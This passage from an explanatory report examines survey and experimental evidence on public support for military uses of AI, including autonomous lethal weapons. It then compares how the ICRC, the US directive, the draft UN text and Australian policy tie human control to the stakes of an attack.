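Support fell most where lethal force and the absence of a human coincided. Going from the human-in-the-loop use to the autonomous one lowered the average by only 0.05 points for the non-lethal uses but by 0.41 for the lethal ones. The difference between these two falls measures how much more the loss of human control seemed to matter when the machine could kill:

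`(4.92 − 4.51) − (5.15 − 5.10) = 0.36`

The extra fall appeared in all nine countries, from about 0.25 points in Taiwan to 0.49 in France. One would expect this pattern if higher stakes made people want human control more, and neither the Australian designs nor the experiments on civilian deaths could show it. But the extra fall is not large. It is about a fifth of the typical spread of answers to the autonomous lethal item.

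Even the autonomous lethal use was not generally unpopular. Only the British average, 3.89, fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale (Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 in one place). British and American answers varied almost as much as if equal numbers had chosen each point on the scale. So although the averages were near the midpoint, many people must have thought this use clearly appropriate and many others clearly inappropriate.

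### What else differed between the six uses

The uses differed in more than lethality and automation. Recommending evacuation routes saves lives, for instance, while jamming a radio does not obviously save or take any. In both human-in-the-loop uses, the AI makes recommendations, so they are hard to distinguish from decision support. Finding a supply route is less harmless than it sounds, because the usual reason for finding one is to attack it.

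The wording of the two autonomous uses is a more serious problem, because only the lethal one included the phrase "without human intervention". The other had an AI system controlling drones that jam communications, and a respondent could easily have imagined an officer supervising them. Some of the extra fall of 0.36 points may therefore come from this difference in wording. A better test would word both items the same way: "AI-controlled drones jam enemy radios without human intervention" and "AI-controlled drones destroy enemy units without human intervention".

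The survey's item on lethal force may also have been too mild. It described a defence system that destroys "enemy units" and mentioned no towns or civilians, so it resembles the Patriot more than a drone searching for people to bomb. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition in principle. If so, the survey understates how strongly people object to the weapons that worry campaigners most.

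Missing answers probably make the averages look more favourable too. Respondents could choose "cannot assess", and the share of these answers ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. About 12% of the whole sample rated none of the six uses. Older people, women and people without higher degrees were more likely to be in this group, and so were people with stronger principled opposition to lethal autonomy.

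### Agreeing with a principle and applying it

To measure principled opposition, Jungherr and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, again from 1 to 7, with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable.

Most people agreed with the "never" statement, which averaged about 6 across the nine countries. Yet the autonomous defence system's average rating was also above the midpoint in eight of those countries.

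| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | AI suggests options for attack | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 4.45 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
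| China | 5.49 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.28 | 5.06 |

Missing answers cannot explain all of this. In Spain, 204 of the 1,000 respondents did not rate the defence system. If all of them had given it a 1, the Spanish average would still have been 4.08.

Some people may have seen no conflict, because "enemy units" could mean incoming drones or empty vehicles, and an officer who switches on a defence system has exercised some control over it. Others probably endorsed the principle without considering what it would rule out. The Fox News poll contained a similar mismatch. In either case, agreement with the "never" statement is a poor estimate of how many people would reject every weapon that breaks it.

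The three statements also don't clearly separate objections in principle from objections to results. Someone who calls autonomous weapons "morally unacceptable" might mean that no machine should kill, or that these machines would kill too many civilians. Horowitz and Maxey's framework puts these objections in different categories, and better performance could answer only the second. The "never" statement comes closer to a pure objection in principle, but the researchers averaged it with the other two.

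### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how each attitude related to support, holding constant the other attitudes, age, gender and education. The coefficient *b* is the difference in support, in points on the seven-point scale, between people one point apart on the attitude.

| Attitude | *b*, average of all six uses | *b*, autonomous lethal use only |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as beneficial to society | 0.45 | 0.53 |
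| Hawkish (accepts military force as a tool of policy) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Sees AI as risky | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Confident in international rules and institutions | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Opposes lethal autonomy in principle | −0.01 (could be chance) | −0.13 |

General enthusiasm for AI was by far the best predictor of how people rated the autonomous defence system. In the model, someone fully convinced of AI's benefits (7) rates the system about 1.6 points higher than an otherwise identical person who is neutral about them (4). A three-point increase in principled opposition lowers the predicted rating by only about 0.4 points.

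Some attitudes vary more than others, so Jungherr and colleagues also compared the coefficients per standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The coefficient for principled opposition was −0.02 for all six uses and −0.17 for the autonomous lethal one. The coefficients for AI's benefits were 0.63 and 0.74, respectively. People who oppose killer robots on principle therefore seem to apply the objection mainly to those weapons, and not to software that reads satellite images.

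The principle could matter a lot despite these weak coefficients, because a regression of this kind explains why people differ and cannot detect the effect of a view they all share. Suppose everyone believed equally strongly that no machine should kill unsupervised, and this belief took one point off each person's rating of the defence system. The principle would explain the whole drop, but its coefficient would be zero because nobody differed on it. People's actual views did vary, but in seven of the nine countries average agreement with the "never" statement was above 6, which leaves little room for people to differ.

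People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that these people may want their own country to have AI before an enemy does, or that some people see AI as powerful for both good and ill.

Another possible explanation is that some respondents pick high numbers whatever the statement. They would appear to love AI, fear it, support its military use and oppose autonomous weapons at once. This could create a positive link between fear and support, and hide part of the negative link between objecting in principle and support. Ipsos screened out some careless respondents, but its checks might not catch everyone with a mild habit of agreeing. The sets of statements on AI's benefits, AI's risks and lethal autonomy included none worded in the opposite direction to correct for this habit.

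### Differences between countries

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and the rest was between people in the same country. Average support across all six uses ranged from 4.61 in the United Kingdom to 5.39 in China. That 0.78-point gap is about half the typical spread of answers among Britons alone. China also had the highest support in the four-country drone experiment summarised by Peace Research Center Prague.

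When Jungherr and colleagues accounted for individual attitudes, the variation between countries fell by 48%. About half the variation arose because some countries have more AI enthusiasts or more hawks than others. Chinese respondents, for example, were much more convinced of AI's benefits than Finns were.

Some of the remaining differences were related to national security concerns. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Trust in the United States was associated with higher support among Americans and Britons, but not elsewhere.

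The country averages are only roughly comparable, because statistical checks suggested that people in different countries may use the scale somewhat differently. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons. Ukrainians might be more tolerant of an autonomous defence system because they need one, or less tolerant because they have seen what these weapons do.

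### Varying lethality and human control separately

The six uses differ in several ways at once, so experiments that vary lethality and human control separately would give a clearer answer. Few researchers have run such an experiment, and the closest studies each give only part of the answer.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much the human and the machine each decided. Greater autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. But it lowered "interpersonal" trust, the kind people place in each other, and people blamed the drone's operator less when a mistake killed civilians.

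If people consider two systems about equally reliable but trust the autonomous one less in another way, better performance may not close the gap in trust. A more accurate drone would make fewer mistakes, but its operator would be no more responsible for those that remained. How much this affects people's choices is unclear, since *Algorithmic Aversion?* found no detectable effect of accountability. The Americans in that research also thought an autonomous drone more likely to hit civilians, which is hard to reconcile with the finding on reliability. One group may have taken "reliable" to mean "works as intended" and the other "spares civilians".

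For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment in October 2023 that varied both lethality and human oversight, with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise and if humans kept some control. The randomized design separates these influences better than the nine-country survey does. But separate effects of lethality and control do not show that control matters *more* when the AI can kill, and career officers may not think like the public.

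Lushenko and colleagues have also surveyed Americans and Israelis about drone strikes, varying whether an operator or a machine had the authority to decide and whether the targets were described in words or shown in pictures. The design could show whether people mind a machine's decision less when they see the victim as less than human, but every version involves a strike, so lethality does not vary.

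The size of the stakes also seems to affect how people rate lethal uses of AI. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), Americans rated 100 uses of AI, and letting AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons came last, at 1.31 on a scale from 1 to 7. Americans in the nine-country survey gave the autonomous defence system 4.31. The three-point gap does not reflect the stakes alone, because the samples and questions were different and people object strongly to nuclear weapons even when a human launches them.

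The same study suggests that people often object for more than one reason. Nuclear launch decisions were the least acceptable use of AI but did not score worst on any single moral quality, such as risk, dishonesty or unnaturalness. People considered launching conventional weapons the riskiest use. The rejection of AI in nuclear decisions seems to combine several objections, so removing one, such as the risk of error, might leave the others.

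### The weapons-and-judges experiment

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) has the most useful design for separating objections in principle from objections to the results. Chan and Kurtis registered a plan to survey about 1,500 Americans in the second half of May 2026, but seem not to have published any results by early December.

The plan randomly assigns each participant to read about either autonomous weapons or AI judges, and about either a fully autonomous system or one in which a human authorises or can override each decision. Participants then choose between the AI system and the existing one, in which humans decide. At first, both systems produce equally good results. The AI system's results then improve by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and anyone who still refuses it hears about larger improvements, up to 100%.

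For weapons, the improvements are in military success, civilian protection and cost, each considered separately. The pattern of a person's answers would reveal a good deal about their reasoning. Someone who accepts the weapon once it protects civilians 10% better, but not however much money it saves, looks like an outcome-conditional opponent with a moral conviction. Chan and Kurtis call people who refuse every improvement "never-switchers", and they are the most likely to object in principle. If a 100% improvement in civilian protection means that no civilians die, a person who still refuses is very unlikely to be worried about errors.

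Comparing the four groups would also show whether human oversight matters more for weapons than for judges. It would if, to use invented figures, oversight cut the share of never-switchers by 20 points for weapons (from 30% to 10%) and by only 5 points for judges (from 20% to 15%). Lethality might not be the reason, though, because a bombing is also final and often secret, whereas a defendant can appeal against a sentence and courts work in public. A non-lethal military system, such as the minesweeping submarine, would have been a closer comparison.

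Chan and Kurtis also planned to let participants cancel or double a real $100 donation to Stop Killer Robots. Anyone who left it alone would earn a 75-cent bonus, and anyone who changed it would earn nothing. Unlike in an ordinary poll, acting on a view would cost participants money, but the expected cost is very small because only one randomly chosen participant's decision would take effect.

### How much of the objection better performance could remove

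Until such results appear, the best estimates of principled opposition come from three earlier questions, which give very different answers.

| Evidence | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|
| Australians who opposed the technologies even if they outperformed humans | 8% |
| Americans who chose the pilot although the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians | About 34% |
| People in 26 countries who opposed autonomous weapons and chose the "moral line" as a reason | About 40% |

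The 40% and 34% figures are probably too high, because both likely include people whose objections were partly practical. The 8% figure may be too low, because the Australian question was about machines that detect and strike "a target", which might not be a person. A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a third of the public would object to a machine deciding to kill, no matter how well it performed.

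Better performance could change many other people's views. About three-quarters of the Australian opponents said they would drop their objection if the machines were better than humans. In the American experiment, the share choosing the pilot fell from about 87% at equal risk to 34% when the machine was much safer, a relative reduction of about 60%. These results suggest that better performance could in principle remove between half and three-quarters of the objection, provided that the improvement protects civilians and people believe it. Armed forces would probably persuade fewer people, since they cannot prove the improvement as clearly as a survey can state it. People persuaded by a good record might also turn against the weapon after one widely reported massacre.

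Many people who would accept an autonomous weapon over a worse alternative might still choose to keep a person in charge of it if human approval had few drawbacks and did not make the strike more dangerous for civilians. The Americans who gave up the pilot did so because keeping one meant a greater risk to villagers, and they were not offered an accurate drone whose strikes a person also approved. The Australians who could choose something similar had to accept worse batteries or video to get it.

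## Rules that already vary human control with the stakes

Some participants wanted more human control over the drone because it could kill, and several rules and proposals for autonomous weapons follow similar reasoning. They are strictest when the target is a person or when civilians are nearby, and looser when a machine attacks objects in an empty place. But when the stakes are high, they often forbid using the weapon or limit its use in advance instead of adding an operator.

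### The Red Cross position

Since 2021, the ICRC has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It has also urged them to restrict all other autonomous weapons.

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the second ban that would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any other weapon whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the pattern a machine looks for, such as a shape or a heat signature.

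The ICRC's reasons are largely practical. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It is also concerned that police might use the weapons and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. But its president and the UN secretary-general also called machines targeting humans a "moral red line" in a joint appeal, reported in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Better software might resolve the concern about surrendering soldiers but not the moral objection.

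For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the area, duration and scale of their use, and recommends using them only in situations where no civilians are present. It also wants people to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

The ICRC recommends that autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon that classified the bus as a target while it carried soldiers might destroy it once it was carrying civilians again, a risk that is much lower with a tank.

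### The American directive

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The policy is meant to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. The earlier model uses the same two quantities, the chance of a wrong decision and the harm it would do, to determine when the benefits of a human check outweigh its drawbacks.

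Under the directive, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Four kinds of system are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and engage only objects
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and engage only objects
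- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar

The first exemption depends on human control, so a drone that bombs people needs no senior review under the directive if an operator selects every target. Lawyers must still review it. The last three depend on the stakes, because none covers a machine that selects people as targets. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

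The directive does not ban machines from targeting people, but it requires testing under realistic conditions and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon must also keep to the time, area and other limits its users intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. This fallback resembles the most popular submarine setting in the Australian study, in which the machine acted alone when its confidence was high and requested permission when it was not.

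### What the UN text would cover

The UN expert group adopted its text on 4 September 2026 as a set of elements for a possible future agreement, so it is not yet binding. Whether the text would cover the minesweeper depends on the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system.

Delegations had argued for years about whether the definition of lethal autonomous weapons should include damage to objects. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2* describes many of them objecting strongly to a definition that would leave it out. Norway pointed out that such a definition would cover only anti-personnel weapons. Under the December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, a system could still count as lethal if its users employed it only to destroy objects.

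The adopted definition is harder to apply. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering a system that can find and attack a target by itself "in a way that results in loss of life". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers built it for. A charge powerful enough to destroy a mine could also kill a diver, so a literal reading would cover the minesweeping submarine even when no people are in the water. A government could reply that the submarine engages mines, and that a mine exploding with nobody nearby kills no one.

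The chair also distinguished between targets that people have chosen and targets that the machine chooses from a category. A submarine sent to destroy six mines that officers had picked out would apparently fall outside the definition, but one sent to destroy any mine it found in a channel could fall within it.

### Control in the UN text

One prohibition in the drafts depends directly on the circumstances. Armed forces may not use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The same drone could therefore be lawful to use over a desert but unlawful over a town. A human operator would help meet this requirement only by making the effects easier to foresee or limit.

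The drafts also contained a list of measures for human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered three days before the adoption, names four:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess legal and ethical questions
- limits on the scale, time, area, type of target and number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the limits of the mission
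- a way to deactivate the weapon

None of these requires a person to approve each attack. Turkey stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control. Russia wanted each state to decide what form control should take.

The December draft would also have restricted autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, to protect civilians. By August 2026, the ICRC was complaining that the restriction to military objectives by nature had disappeared. The text changed again in the last week. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that important paragraphs had gone and that a few delegations had demanded changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. The drafts are therefore a better guide to what most governments would accept than to the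 agreed wording. However, the chair said that the final text still specifies how people should exercise control.

### The November 2026 review conference

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference in Geneva did not authorise the treaty negotiations that supporters had hoped for. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology.

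The 128 member states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

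### Australia's policy and its own machines

Australia has relied on legal reviews and the "system of control" it described to the UN in 2019, rather than a fixed rule about when a person must approve an attack. In 2023, it joined the United States, Britain and several other countries in proposing that armed forces limit a weapon's targets, area and duration where necessary to comply with existing law. This approach can be stricter over a town than in open water, but commanders and lawyers have to work out how much stricter in each case.

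Australia already faces this question. In September 2025, the government announced an A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet of Ghost Sharks, large autonomous submarines that Anduril builds for surveillance and strike. In December 2025, a Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed in Australia, destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Boeing reported that the authorisation to fire came from an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed command aircraft.

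Neither machine closely matches the ones in the study. A human made the decision in the Ghost Bat test even though the target carried nobody, which makes sense early on, when nobody knows how often the machine will go wrong. The Ghost Shark shows that a submarine isn't always the low-stakes case. A minesweeper's mistake might injure a diver, but a submarine that attacks the wrong ship could kill everyone aboard.

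### The two machines under each rule

The table shows how each set of rules applies to the study's default machines, which can attack without human approval. The UN row uses the measures in the 2026 drafts.

| | Minesweeper in empty water | Minesweeper near civilian divers | Drone over a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ICRC proposal** | Allowed, with supervision and limits on area and time | Should not operate autonomously while the divers are there | Banned if it targets people, and should not attack objects autonomously while civilians are present |
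| **US directive** | Senior review before development and fielding | The same review, and commanders must take appropriate care | The same review, and commanders must take appropriate care |
| **UN drafts** | If it counts as lethal, limits on area, time and targets, and a way to deactivate it | The same, with limits tight enough to keep the danger to divers within the law | Prohibited if its users cannot anticipate and limit the effects; otherwise the same limits |
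| **Australian approach** | Legal review, then controls suited to the mission | The same, with precautions to protect the divers | The same, and expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage |

The American row changes least because the senior review mainly covers the weapon, not each place where commanders use it. The minesweeper needs that review even in empty water, since it uses explosive force and does not defend a base or vessel against an incoming attack. If an operator had to select every mine, the minesweeper would count as semi-autonomous and be exempt. If it asked permission only in doubtful cases, the setting that 61% of participants chose, it would still need the review.

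The ICRC's answer for the drone depends partly on the target. A drone that looks for fighters would fall under the ban. One that bombs a house where fighters are meeting would break the restriction on targets, because a house is not military by nature. A tank parked outside would be a permissible type of target, but the neighbours' presence would still count against attacking it autonomously.

### Where the rules and the participants differ

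The participant who insisted on a human in the loop "over areas where people live" and the ICRC both treat the presence of civilians as decisive. The participant would let the drone fly there with an operator, while the ICRC would rather keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether, even under supervision. But a drone whose operator chose each target would not be an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, so the two positions might be compatible in practice.

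Participants and the ICRC differ more over accuracy. If engineers reduced the drone's error rate from 2% to 0.01%, participants who wanted an operator only to prevent mistakes might no longer want one, but the ICRC's ban on targeting people would still apply. At that error rate, only people who object in principle to machines targeting people would clearly support the ban. Others might support it because they doubt that any army could achieve or prove such a low rate.

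The ICRC's proposed rules also do not depend only on how many people could die. They would ban a machine that targets a single soldier but could allow one that sinks a warship with 200 sailors aboard, because the warship is an object. One reason for the distinction is that software can recognise a warship more reliably than a soldier's surrender. But someone who thinks human control should increase with the number of lives at risk would still find the rule odd.

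### What public preferences can justify

Surveys can show which designs people would accept and reveal concerns that experts overlooked. One such concern in the Australian study was getting the machines back. Designers can act on such findings without treating the survey results as binding.

A common objection is that lay people misunderstand military practice. They may picture an operator making the whole decision in the seconds before a strike, when in a planned operation staff may have spent days choosing the target and weapon and estimating the harm to civilians. Someone who doesn't know this might accept less reliability to have an operator who merely repeats an earlier decision, or might reject an operator because they believe nobody has checked anything and one person could not make a difference.

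Researchers can reduce this problem by explaining the process and checking that participants understand it. Participants don't need military training to judge that killing a family is worse than losing a submarine, but they do need to know something about targeting to judge whether an operator would save the family. Surveys are therefore better evidence about which harms people most want to avoid than about which feature would prevent them.

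Majority support also can't make an unlawful design lawful. In the Australian study, 72% of participants did not buy human assistance for the drone, but that doesn't permit an air force to bomb a town without considering the residents. The study also surveyed only people in Australia, while the most likely victims of the drone's bombs would be people elsewhere. In the experiment on war strategies, Americans gave far less weight to foreign civilians' lives than to their own soldiers' lives. The laws of war protect civilians of every nationality, partly because the public on one side may care too little about civilians on the other.

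This is a strong argument against using a poll to weaken the law, but the law permits many designs. For example, a navy could legally ask an operator about every mine or only about the doubtful ones. Public preferences are a good reason to choose one lawful design over another. They may also influence the law itself through the Martens Clause, though lawyers disagree about how much.

Popularity also doesn't make a design morally right. If 90% of people were happy to let machines choose whom to kill, those who object in principle would have no reason to change their minds. One advantage of asking people to explain their choices is that anyone can assess the reasons participants gave on their merits. The argument that bombs over homes need a human check is equally good however many people accept it.

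A country may always hold its own forces to a higher standard than the law does, and public opinion is usually a safer reason to add restrictions than to remove them. But added restrictions can also lead to deaths. In the Nigerian village scenario, a government that insisted on the human pilot even when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians would put the villagers at greater risk.
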